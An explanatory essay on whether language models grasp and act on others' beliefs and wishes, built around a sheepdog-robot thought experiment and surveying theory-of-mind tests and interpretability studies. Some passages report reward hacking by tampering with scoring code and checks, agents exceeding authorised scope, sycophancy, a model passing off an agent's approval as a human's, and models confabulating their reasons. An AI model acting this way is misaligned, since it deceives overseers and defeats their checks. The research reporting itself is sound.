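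In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tests like the one about Sally's marble. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 93%, about the level of a nine-year-old. The version Kosinski published in 2024 was harder to pass. It used forty tasks that a research assistant had written without knowing the hypothesis, so that models could not have memorised them. To solve a task, a model had to get eight variants of it right, including some in which the character's belief was true. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) puts at about the level of a six-year-old.

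Tomer Ullman, also a psychologist, had objected in 2023 that small changes to the tests made the models fail. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still predicted that they would believe it contained chocolate. It seemed to respond to the familiar outline of the story, much as a robot with a rule about hurdles would respond to any hurdle, even one the shepherd could see through.

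In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, misdirection and indirect requests, but worse at noticing a faux pas. The indirect requests are closest to the shepherd's case, because the listener has to work out what a speaker wants from a remark that does not mention it.

Companies have since replaced all these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Ullman's method is still useful because it changes only one fact, which should change the answer, as the storm does in the sheepdog robot's trials.

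### Newer models and newer tests

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, does much better on the older kind of test. People who know where an object really is tend to overestimate how likely someone else is to look there, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was nearly perfect and did not show this bias. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, gave the right container a probability of only 12% to 35%. Its answers seemed to reflect where the object could be rather than where the character believed it was.

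Ackerman tested whether models can also act on what others believe. In his game, the model belongs to a team of two and reads a description of people entering and leaving a room while others move objects between containers. It then learns which player must name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can pass, or it can lose half a point to tell another player something or ask a question. It should tell its teammate that somebody swapped a ball for a banana if the teammate was out of the room at the time, but not if the teammate already knows.

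Ackerman gave the game to 28 models released since May 2024 and to ten people recruited through online groups about AI safety, whom he did not consider typical. When the models had to choose immediately, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched people at judging what others knew. When the models could write out their reasoning first, even older ones were good at judging what others knew, and the best were nearly perfect on every task.

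The models had most trouble recognising their own ignorance. If the model's character has left the room and other people are still inside, the contents may have changed, so it should ask its teammate. No model did much better than chance at this without writing out its reasoning, although some recent models that did so matched people. The same failure would leave the sheepdog robot with no reason to ask the shepherd anything, even if it were good at working out what he knows.

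*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used a coordination game. Two models each play a person with a particular job, see the same four words, and try to pick the same word without communicating. For a baker and a gardener, the words might be "bread", "rose", "seed" and "time". If both players know both jobs, "seed" is the sensible choice. If only the baker knows both, the gardener has no reason to think of bread, so the baker should pick "rose" and the gardener should expect this. If neither knows the other's job, they should both pick "time", which is an equally natural choice for anyone.

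Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other models made it only 20% to 30% of the time, usually because the better-informed player didn't account for what its partner didn't know. Even Gemini did poorly when neither player knew the other's job, unless its instructions told it to consider what its partner knew. But the game had only ten sets of words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them and graded the models' reasoning. Most of the other models were also much smaller. The results show that one leading model can take its partner's knowledge into account, but they are a poor guide to how far ahead of other leading models it is.

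Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play repeated games against computer opponents that adapted to them. In one game an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5, as the employee, earned about as much as 67 human players. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted to more and less sophisticated opponents better than people did.

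The researchers also told some models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. This raised GPT-4.1's average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8 points a round, and its predictions were better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were significantly worse than chance. A model can therefore score higher without getting better at predicting its opponent's moves, perhaps because the extra step makes it change its choices more often.

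The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. A weakness found in GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro may not be present in their successors.

### Stating a belief and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found that models can often identify what a person knows but fail to use this to predict what the person will do. The test has 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to judge whether Mary is aware of the mould, predict whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, judge whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

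| Model | What the person is aware of | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15% is so far below chance that the model must be making the same mistake repeatedly. It seems to judge Mary as if she knew about the mould, which it has read about and she has not. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It gave the same answer after reasoning step by step, because none of the steps addressed whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

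The gap may be partly an effect of how Gu and colleagues built the test. In every story the person is unaware of the important fact, so the right answer to the awareness question is always no. A model that tends to answer no would score well without working out what the person knows. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%. The smaller model's higher score more likely comes from a tendency to answer no than from a better grasp of what people know. The leading models probably do understand the stories, but their awareness scores are weaker evidence of this than they appear to be.

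Reminding a model of its own answer helps a great deal, even though the reminder contains no new information. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw the awareness question again with its own answer, its score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging it. The reminder helped GPT-4o less, and it still judged only 42.2% of the actions correctly.

The gap has not narrowed steadily in newer models. GPT-5 came out nearly a year after o1-preview and did worse on both behaviour and judgement. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) found the gap again, but tested only fairly small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour, and its behaviour score rose to 63.2% with a reminder. Gu and colleagues reported 88.1% on awareness and 38.5% on behaviour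 for the same model, which shows that the exact size of the gap depends on the method. The difference may come from the scoring, since Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer.

Saxena and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap. A model might be unable to get from a belief to an action, or it might have that ability but fail to use it under ordinary conditions. Results with reminders and worked examples support the second explanation for some tasks. But worked examples from related stories raised Llama's score for predicting behaviour to 66.0% while lowering its score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. On a harder test, about beliefs that change over time, the models were wrong more often than right even when given a table of everyone's mental states.

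Ackerman's game suggests a similar explanation. He tested recent models without letting them reason in writing. When he asked some of them directly what the teammate falsely believed, they were right 99.7% of the time, but models acting in the corresponding part of the game chose correctly only 64.3% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair, because half of the choices in the game involved a teammate whose belief was true, and the models' typical mistake was to tell people things they already believed. But when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, the models acting in the game chose correctly 97.4% of the time. They could act on a belief once it was written out for them, which is probably why written reasoning helps so much.

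Acting over many steps is harder than choosing one move. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are programs that use a language model to take a series of actions, in a simulated house. Each agent had private information and could send only a few messages. On a set of hard tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3.3% of single attempts but correctly answered 44.2% of the questions about what its partners knew. Gemini Pro succeeded in 6.7% of single attempts and answered 63.3% of the questions correctly. Agents typically failed by withholding information that a partner needed or by ignoring what a partner could not do.

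Juneja and colleagues checked that the agents could complete each task when every agent had all the information, so the failures weren't due to an inability to act in the simulated house. However, they generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that leading models had already failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini Pro completed 39.2% but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions about its partners, so models don't always answer such questions better than they act.

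If the robot answered correctly, the shepherd would know that it could work out what he wanted when he asked, but not whether it had done so when it sped up, or whether that was why it sped up.

### When the wording and the purpose conflict

The shepherd said "faster" but wanted to lose a sheep. An agent doing office or programming work often faces a similar difference between what its operator specifies and what the operator wants. For example, an operator may tell it to make a program pass a set of checks when the purpose is a working program. The agent could make the program pass by altering the checks.

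The clearest evidence about such conflicts comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores on programming and AI research tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task setup, which researchers call reward hacking. METR had tried the tasks on people beforehand to check that the instructions were clear. When METR asked the models about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed that they were aware users would not want them. METR concluded that the models could understand what users wanted but seemed not to share their goals.

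METR's evidence that the models could recognise the users' wishes is strong, but it is less clear that they considered those wishes while cheating. The SimpleToM reminders show that a question can prompt a model to use knowledge it was not using, so some of the models may have considered the user's view only when METR asked about it. One way to test this would be to ask before the task starts. If a model says that the user would object to altering the scoring code and then alters it anyway, forgetting is unlikely to be the explanation.

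*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a post on LessWrong, describes tests of leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic in four scenarios. The models gamed the scenarios to varying degrees, and small changes in the instructions had a large effect. Four scenarios are too few to estimate how often models do this in general. But if rewording an instruction changes how often a model cheats, its cheating rate would mean little without the exact instructions.

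A test for the sheepdog robot would have to count at least four responses: doing what the order says, doing what the shepherd wants, asking him, and departing from the order in a way he doesn't want. It would also need ordinary cases in which the robot should follow the standing rule. If the shepherd wants to lose a sheep in 100 fields, and in another 100 wants to keep them all but is impatient, a robot that always drops the slowest sheep after two orders would be right in the first 100 and lose 100 wanted sheep in the others. Testing it only where the wording and the purpose conflict would give it a perfect score. For this reason, Ackerman balanced his game so that a model that always told its teammate everything would be right only half the time.

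Following what an operator seems to want can also go wrong. Mirsky discusses a version of ChatGPT that became so agreeable that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "too sycophanty and annoying". She considers a model that resists this tendency mildly disobedient, because it ignores the user's implied wish for agreement. Someone who asks whether their business plan is sound may hope to hear yes, but they ask because they want to avoid losing money. A model that says yes just to satisfy that hope has identified it correctly but doesn't help the person avoid a loss.

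In 2026, after METR's findings, AI companies disclosed further cases in which agents had exceeded the scope people had authorised. An agent can do this because it misread its limits or because it understood them and carried on, and overstepping alone does not show which.

### Knowing a wish without serving it

Working out what someone wants and acting to bring it about are separate parts of a program. The goal-inferring robot's designer could keep the part that estimates what the shepherd wants and replace the rule for acting on that estimate.

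Suppose the manufacturer has trained the robot to get home quickly. Bringing in the whole flock takes 30 minutes, and leaving the lame sheep behind cuts that to 20. A storm is coming, and the robot puts the probability that the shepherd wants to lose the sheep at 0.05. It leaves the sheep anyway, because it scores a point for each minute saved and none for doing what he wants. If he later asked the robot whether he had wanted this, it could truthfully say that he almost certainly had not.

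This robot has the same model of the operator as the original and overrides the same standing rule, but it does not serve him. In the storm trial, it would behave like the accumulator robot. So a robot that fails the trial may have misunderstood the shepherd, or it may have understood him but had a different goal. Questioning the robot could help distinguish these cases, if it answers honestly.

Conversely, an assistant can protect someone without a model of their wishes if its designer has chosen the right rules, as the follower can in the game that Hornig and Mirsky analysed.

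Lying in Ackerman's game is a small example of understanding used against the person understood. A player can give up half a point to tell an opponent something false. This is worthwhile only if the opponent would otherwise have been right, so a good liar has to consider what the opponent believes. Models that wrote out their reasoning were much better at this than models that did not. The game allows lying and Ackerman counted it as a correct move, so the models did nothing wrong. But he found that the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, although they were generally better at the game. He suggested that the way the companies trained the models' character might be the reason. If so, training can change what a model does with its understanding without reducing it.

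Nobody could have seen this separation in McFarland's story, because a robot in a hurry to get home would also have left the lame sheep. To learn whether a robot serves its operator, someone has to watch it when serving him means giving up something its training rewarded.

### Leaked answers

The models that did well may have already seen the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that false-belief stories and their solutions are all over the internet, so they are probably in most models' training data. A single success is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Writing new stories, as Kosinski's assistant did, prevents a model from reciting an answer, but the model can still recognise a familiar kind of story and fill in the usual ending.

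Leaked test questions can raise a model's scores but can't easily explain its failures. Leaks may be part of the reason models are better at stating what someone believes than at using that information, if they have read many questions about where Sally will look and few about whether to give up half a point to tell her. SimpleToM's stories have been public since 2024, so later models could have trained on them, although GPT-5's modest scores suggest that this did not help it much. Recent models' success in Ackerman's game is better evidence than success on a standard test, because he designed the game to be unlike anything in their training data and searched a collection of text to check.

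He also varied how much the models had to track. In some scenarios a teammate's belief became false and then true again, because people moved an object and moved it back while the teammate was outside. These extra changes of belief lowered the scores of models that answered without reasoning, while extra events that affected nobody's belief had little consistent effect. If a model were only matching the story to a familiar outline, there would be no obvious reason for changes of belief to be harder than other events, so this is some of the best behavioural evidence that recent models track what others believe.

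### Human tests for machines

Even a fair test may measure different things in people and in models. Psychologists use the Sally and Anne story because a child who gives the right answer can usually do many related things, such as keeping a secret or noticing that someone is lost. The story takes a minute, and it stands in for abilities that would take weeks to observe. Nobody can assume that the same abilities come together in a language model. The people in Ackerman's game did about equally well on all its tasks, while the models could be excellent at judging a teammate's knowledge and hopeless at judging their own. (The link is not perfect in people either. Saxena and colleagues mention clinical groups who can say what others believe but have trouble using it.)

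Tests designed for humans can also underestimate a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that small models, and models not trained to follow instructions, often have trouble with the format of a question. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to different endings of a story.

Sohail and colleagues warn that a person and a language model may make identical choices by different processes. To investigate these processes, they fitted mathematical models to the choices in their games. One, for instance, represented a player who only learns which moves are rewarded, and another represented a player who considers how the opponent will react. People's choices in the inspection game fitted the second kind best. This narrows the possible explanations but does not remove the logical problem raised by the animal experiments.

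*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) shows that a close fit to a model of human reasoning can mislead. In a simple task about which container a character would open, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model that took account of the character's beliefs, desires and costs. But that model predicted "the box" 85% of the time, so even a crude rule would have looked fairly human. GPT-4o did better than the crude rule, and this task alone might have suggested that it understood other minds much as people do, but the paper concludes that it lacks core features of theory of mind.

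## Looking inside the machine

McFarland's shepherd asked the designer why the robot had broken its rule, but didn't ask what had changed inside it just before it sped up. The designer can answer that question if somebody wrote the program by hand, but may not be able to if the robot learned its behaviour, as a language model does. Researchers have had to develop ways of finding out what happens inside systems that learn.

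### Code and logs

The code shows everything the robot could have done, but if it contains two ways to override the rule, it doesn't show which one the robot used that afternoon. To find out, the shepherd also needs a log of the values the program held from second to second.

An engineer looking for an explicit representation of the shepherd's wish has to find McFarland's item and its user. The item should change when the evidence about the shepherd's wish changes. The engineer can't identify it by name, since a programmer can call a timer "operator_wish", and so has to run the program in different circumstances and see whether the value changes. The user is the part of the program that reads the item, and here it must affect the robot's speed. The engineer can then replay the afternoon from the log with only that item changed. If the robot now stays with the lame sheep, the item affected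 its behavior.

The accumulator robot passes most of this inspection. Its running penalty is stored in memory, the part of the program that sets the speed reads it, and changing it changes what the robot does. But the penalty rises just as fast in a storm as in fine weather, so it doesn't represent what the shepherd wants. Changing a stored item can therefore show that it affects the robot's behavior without showing what it represents.

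In the goal-inferring robot, the item is the probability that the shepherd wants the lame sheep left behind. After two orders, this probability is 0.57 in fine weather and 0.05 in a storm. If the engineer swaps the two values, the robot keeps the flock together in fine weather and leaves the lame sheep behind in a storm, even though the shepherd's orders have not changed.

Another robot could calculate this probability only to display it, while an accumulator sets its speed. The table compares the three robots when the shepherd gives his orders at 0 and 4 seconds in fine weather.

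| What the engineer changes | Accumulator robot | Goal-inferring robot | Robot with a display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Leaves the sheep at 7 seconds | Leaves the sheep at 4 seconds | Leaves the sheep at 7 seconds and displays 0.57 |
| Resets the running penalty to 0 at 6 seconds | Leaves the sheep at 11 seconds | Has no running penalty | Leaves the sheep at 11 seconds and displays 0.57 |
| Holds the probability at 0.05 | Has no such probability | Keeps the flock together | Leaves the sheep at 7 seconds and displays 0.05 |

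The robot with a display contains a good estimate of what the shepherd wants, and it does what he wants, but the estimate doesn't cause its behavior. Someone who read only its memory would think that it had understood him and acted on that understanding.

An engineer can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a variable that does affect the override. Suppose a robot leaves the sheep when either the probability passes 0.5 or the running penalty reaches 10. Holding the probability at 0.05 delays the override by only three seconds, because the penalty still triggers it, so the engineer might conclude that the probability has no real effect. To see its effect clearly, the engineer has to hold the penalty at zero while changing the probability.

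### When the designer does not know

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, and engineers can see each one without knowing what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, contrast studying language models with studying people. Researchers can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but this doesn't work with a model because it can't receive the money. However, they can read and change any value inside a model, and restart it from the same state as often as they like.

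A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers and revises the lists in a series of steps called layers. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. The model uses the final list to choose its next word, so anything it has worked out about the shepherd can affect the answer only if it is already somewhere in the lists.

Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small separate program that sees the model's internal activity but not the text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

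P(the statement is true) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any total into a probability. To build a probe for a sheepdog robot run by a language model, researchers would record x in a few hundred fields where they knew what the shepherd wanted, fit w and b to that data, and test the probe on other fields.

A successful probe shows that the model's activity differs between the two kinds of field, but the difference may have little to do with the shepherd. If shepherds in the sample usually wanted to lose a sheep when it was badly lame, a probe could succeed by detecting bad limps. Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes Azaria and Mitchell had built to tell whether a model takes a sentence to be true were detecting something other than truth. The probes did well on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital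 of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

The other weakness is that a probe can read information the model does not use, as the robot with a display illustrates. Researchers therefore also intervene, changing the internal activity and watching what the model does.

### Beliefs of characters in stories

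In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both methods on Mistral-7B, a small model that is now obsolete. In one story, Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk, with or without her seeing. The researchers gave the model the story followed by a statement about what the jug contained. They trained probes on each attention head to tell whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think it was.

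The activity of many heads indicated what was true in the story. Most heads indicated what Noor believed no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activity of the most informative heads in various directions while the model answered questions about such stories.

| Push applied to Mistral-7B | Correct when the character's belief is true | Correct when it is false | Both versions correct |
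|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Towards "the character believes it but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The third row is a reason to be cautious about probes, because the researchers could read the character's belief from these heads, but pushing along the same direction did nothing useful. They suggested that a stronger signal about the facts may have drowned out the belief signal. Only pushing along the direction that separated the character's belief from the facts made a large difference.

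That result could also mean only that the push made the model favour answers that differ from the facts, which would help with false beliefs and hurt with true ones. This fits the results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B. The same kind of push raised its score for false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered its score for true ones from 73% to 63%. The share of stories with both versions correct barely changed, from 37% to 38%, and a random push did slightly better. In Mistral that share nearly doubled, so a general preference for answers that contradict the facts can't fully explain its result.

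Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tried to work out the procedure a model follows in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, using two-sentence stories, such as one in which Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in her container, and "unknown" when asked what she believes is in Bob's, unless the story says she could see him.

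One proposal is that the model labels the people, containers and drinks by order of appearance. When a question mentions Carla, the model finds the drink whose labels match hers, identifies it as the second drink, and only then retrieves the word "coffee".

They tested this by copying activity into the original story from another one, in which Carla comes first and has tea. When they copied the activity at the end of the question from any layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the activity contained the answer itself. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The proposal predicts this mistake, because at that stage the activity would represent only "the first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. Correctly predicting such an odd mistake is much better evidence for the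 proposal than a high probe score.

The same method can show how a model tracks what people can see, which matters when a hedge hides the lame sheep from the shepherd. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which one character can't see the other, and replaced the model's activity for the sentence that says so with activity from a version in which she can. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing the activity for that sentence alone changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing it for the question and answer alone did so from layer 31. In between, they had to replace both, which suggests that the model was connecting the two in those layers.

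So the model had something like an internal record of who could see whom, and its answers depended on it. The evidence is limited, because the researchers used only stories that the model had answered correctly, and the stories stated explicitly who could see what. Matching names to drinks also doesn't by itself show that the model was working out what someone believes, since it would need the same procedure to say who had filled which container. Tracking who can see whom is closer to representing a belief, but Prakash and colleagues were less sure what information the model's internal activity contains in that case.

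### Words the model does not say

Reading one variable at a time requires researchers to know what they are looking for. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a more general method on models made by Anthropic, where they work. They measured how a small change in activity at each layer affects the final layer, at that word and later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. This gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary:

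word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

h is the activity at the chosen layer, J is its average effect on the final layer, and W is the model's own conversion from final activity to word scores. The function "norm" rescales the result, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those the activity tends to make the model say at some point, even if it doesn't say them this time.

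The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Most failures occurred when the original concept had scored weakly before the swap.

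This is the same as swapping 0.57 and 0.05, but in a machine that nobody programmed by hand. To test a sheepdog robot this way, researchers would look for a concept such as "separate" after the second order, swap it for "hurry", and see whether the robot stays with the lame sheep.

Gurnee and colleagues also found real counterparts to the robot with a display. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then said French when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Only some of the tasks depended on "Spanish", although the researchers could read it about equally often in all of them.

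In another experiment, the researchers built probes for the unspoken middle steps and split each probe into a part made of these word directions and a remainder. The word part made up only about 10% to 15% of the probe, but swapping it produced the matching answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the word part fixed, as an engineer would hold the running penalty. Most of what a probe detects may therefore have little influence on the answer.

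Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method produces a list of words without showing how they fit together. If "shepherd", "lame" and "leave" all scored highly, the robot might represent that the shepherd wants to leave the lame sheep, or that he is afraid of having to leave it. The experiments with Bob and Carla are better at showing which belief belongs to whom, but they depend on very simple stories. Researchers would need both kinds of test for the sheepdog robot.

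### What a model represents about its user

Gurnee and colleagues looked at what happens while a model reads a message from its user, which is closer to the shepherd's case than reading a story, because a character in a story is not an operator. In one message, the user said they had taken some Tylenol and all their pain was gone. At that point, before the user had asked for anything, the words "safe" and "safely" scored highly if the dose was 1,000 milligrams. If it was 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose, the words were "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the version of the model that Anthropic had not yet trained as an assistant, the words at the same point were "pain", "now" and "feels" whatever the dose.

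In nine other messages, users mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" again scored highly while the trained model was still processing the message, and scored lower in the untrained version.

A sheepdog robot with this ability might detect that something was wrong as soon as it heard the second order. But these words describe the model's assessment of the user's situation, and recognizing that a dose is dangerous doesn't require considering what the user wants or believes. The comparison also relied on reading the words, which provides weaker evidence than swapping them.

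Reading the words would still help answer a question that METR's tests left open, which is whether models that cheat consider the user's wishes at the time. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a model had a subordinate agent approve its action, then presented this as a human's approval. The words "fake" and "fraud" scored highly while it wrote the message. This is a single case, but it suggests that the model represented the approval as false at the time, not only when questioned later.

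### When to call it a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model is like a belief. They wrote these for a model's beliefs about the world, but the standards also fit a robot's belief about its operator.

- **Accuracy.** The representation should usually be right where we would expect the model to know the answer. The robot's item should be high when shepherds want a sheep left and low when they don't.
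- **Coherence.** It should be consistent. If the robot gives 0.57 to the shepherd wanting the sheep left, it should give 0.43 to his not wanting that, and "quicker" should affect it as much as "faster".
- **Uniformity.** The same representation should work across subjects. An item that stands for the shepherd's wishes about lame sheep should also work for gates, dogs and healthy sheep.
- **Use.** The representation should guide what the model does.

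All four criteria are matters of degree. The accumulator's running penalty scores well on use but badly on accuracy, because it is just as high when the shepherd is merely in a hurry. The goal-inferring robot's probability is coherent and the robot uses it, but the probability fails on uniformity because it concerns only one wish about one sheep. That result seems right for a robot whose grasp of its operator is real but very narrow.

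Murray Shanahan and others reject the whole project, arguing that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system was selected for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people track the truth in many matters because it helped them do that. A model could likewise track what is true, or what an operator wants, because doing so improves its predictions. This shows that models could have beliefs, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

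Herrmann and Levinstein also want a belief-like representation to be useful to the people studying it, so one that nobody could interpret or measure would not count. That is reasonable advice for researchers, but a realist could object that a robot's estimate of what its operator wants would still affect the robot's behavior even if no one ever found it.

Behaviour can also support attributing a belief to a model, even if no one has located that belief inside it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes ten models that researchers trained only on brief reactions expressing one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being worthless or incapable. The models' answers to a questionnaire by clinicians then moved towards the trained belief by 14 to 24 percentage points, even at levels of the questionnaire that the training had not covered.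 Neither a general shift towards gloom or cheerfulness nor similar wording explained this. The researchers had predicted some of the effects using a theory from cognitive therapy. A functionalist could reasonably say that these models had acquired the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein, who doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a model, would want to know what had changed inside the models.

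### The machine's own account

The shepherd could also have asked the robot for its reasons. Slavkovik and colleagues hold that it is "meaningless" to make machines capable of non-compliance unless they can also give considered reasons for it. They distinguish an account, which records what the machine tried and what happened, from a justification, which must show why it made this decision and why it could not have made another.

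The accumulator could truthfully say, "Your orders went unmet until the penalty reached 10," but that would be a poor justification. The goal-inferring robot could say that it had estimated a 57% chance that the shepherd wanted the sheep left, and that its limit was 50%. This is a better reason, though the shepherd might be alarmed to learn how unsure the robot had been.

In their paper on groups of agents, Slavkovik and colleagues add that reasons are needed to tell an intentional violation from an unintentional one, and a justified exception from ordinary disobedience. A robot that left the sheep because the shepherd wanted it gone would have made an exception, while one that left it to get home sooner would have been disobedient, but either could say "I thought you wanted it left". The paper requires a justification to rest on some part of the process that led to the decision, and nobody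 can check that from what the robot says.

An engineer can easily check a robot with hand-written code by changing the item it cites as its reason and seeing whether it still overrides its rule. The robot with a display would fail this check, because it could accurately report a probability of 0.57 that had no effect on its speed.

Language models can fail in the same way. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Sonnet 4.5 read passages with lines of 40-odd characters. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representations of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties, it reported a line length of 65 instead of 46. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept breaking lines at the old width. The model used the line length by one route to report it and by another to break lines, so asking for the length tested only the first route.

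Models also give reasons for choices they did not make. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began its answer for it with the option it had not preferred. At that point the word "BUT" scored highly inside the model, far more so than when they had inserted the option it did prefer. The model still argued for the inserted option in 88% of cases. In 11% it stopped, and in one case it said that it had no preferences. When they inserted a factual error or an opinion that plainly did not fit the person described, it defended the insertion only 3% of the time. If a fault made such a robot leave the sheep, it might give the shepherd a fluent defence of leaving them.

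Researchers arranged these situations to separate a model's words from its workings, so the percentages don't show how often models misreport their reasons in ordinary use. There is also evidence that written reasoning can contribute to a model's answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the word directions, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on school mathematics problems if it had to answer at once, but its performance fell far less if it could write out its working. The model was apparently using the written steps to solve the problems. A robot's written reasoning is therefore better evidence when the robot produces it before acting and could not have managed without it. The engineer can test whether the robot relies on its reasoning by altering a line and seeing whether the robot acts differently.

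Training a model to give reasons may change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in similar tasks when nobody interrupted, and suppressing the ethical words inside it undid part of the improvement. This gives some support to Slavkovik and colleagues' demand, since a machine that learns to justify itself may come to act on its justifications.

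### Who could accept this evidence

McFarland's realist should be satisfied if an item inside the robot tracks the shepherd's wish in varied circumstances and changing only that item changes the robot's speed. In a language model, the item would be a direction across thousands of numbers instead of a single entry, but it would still be physically identifiable, since researchers can find and alter it. This evidence also meets most of Davidson's requirement that a belief must cause the act in the right way, because it rules out the case where the robot worked out the wish but a timer made it accelerate.

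A functionalist doesn't need a separate item, but can use the same experiments to learn whether the robot would also succeed in new fields. Someone who follows Dennett could ignore the robot's insides as long as the intentional stance predicts its behavior well, though they would soon have reason to change their predictions if the robot proved to be an accumulator. Arnold and colleagues hold that a truly disobedient agent must understand what it violates, so they would want a further item that stands for "keep the flock together" and is overridden by the shepherd's wish.

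None of this could persuade Searle. An engineer could enter his room and replace the string that means "the operator wants the lame sheep out" with one that means "the operator is in a hurry". The robot would slow down, which would count as a successful intervention, but the man following the rules would understand no more than before.

It also could not satisfy someone who thinks that understanding a wish requires experience. Prakash and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence of sentience. Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings with theories of which information in the brain is available for speech and reasoning, but take no position on whether a model feels anything. If a shepherd wants to know whether the robot will leave the right sheep next time, an engineer with the log can help more than either side of the dispute about experience.
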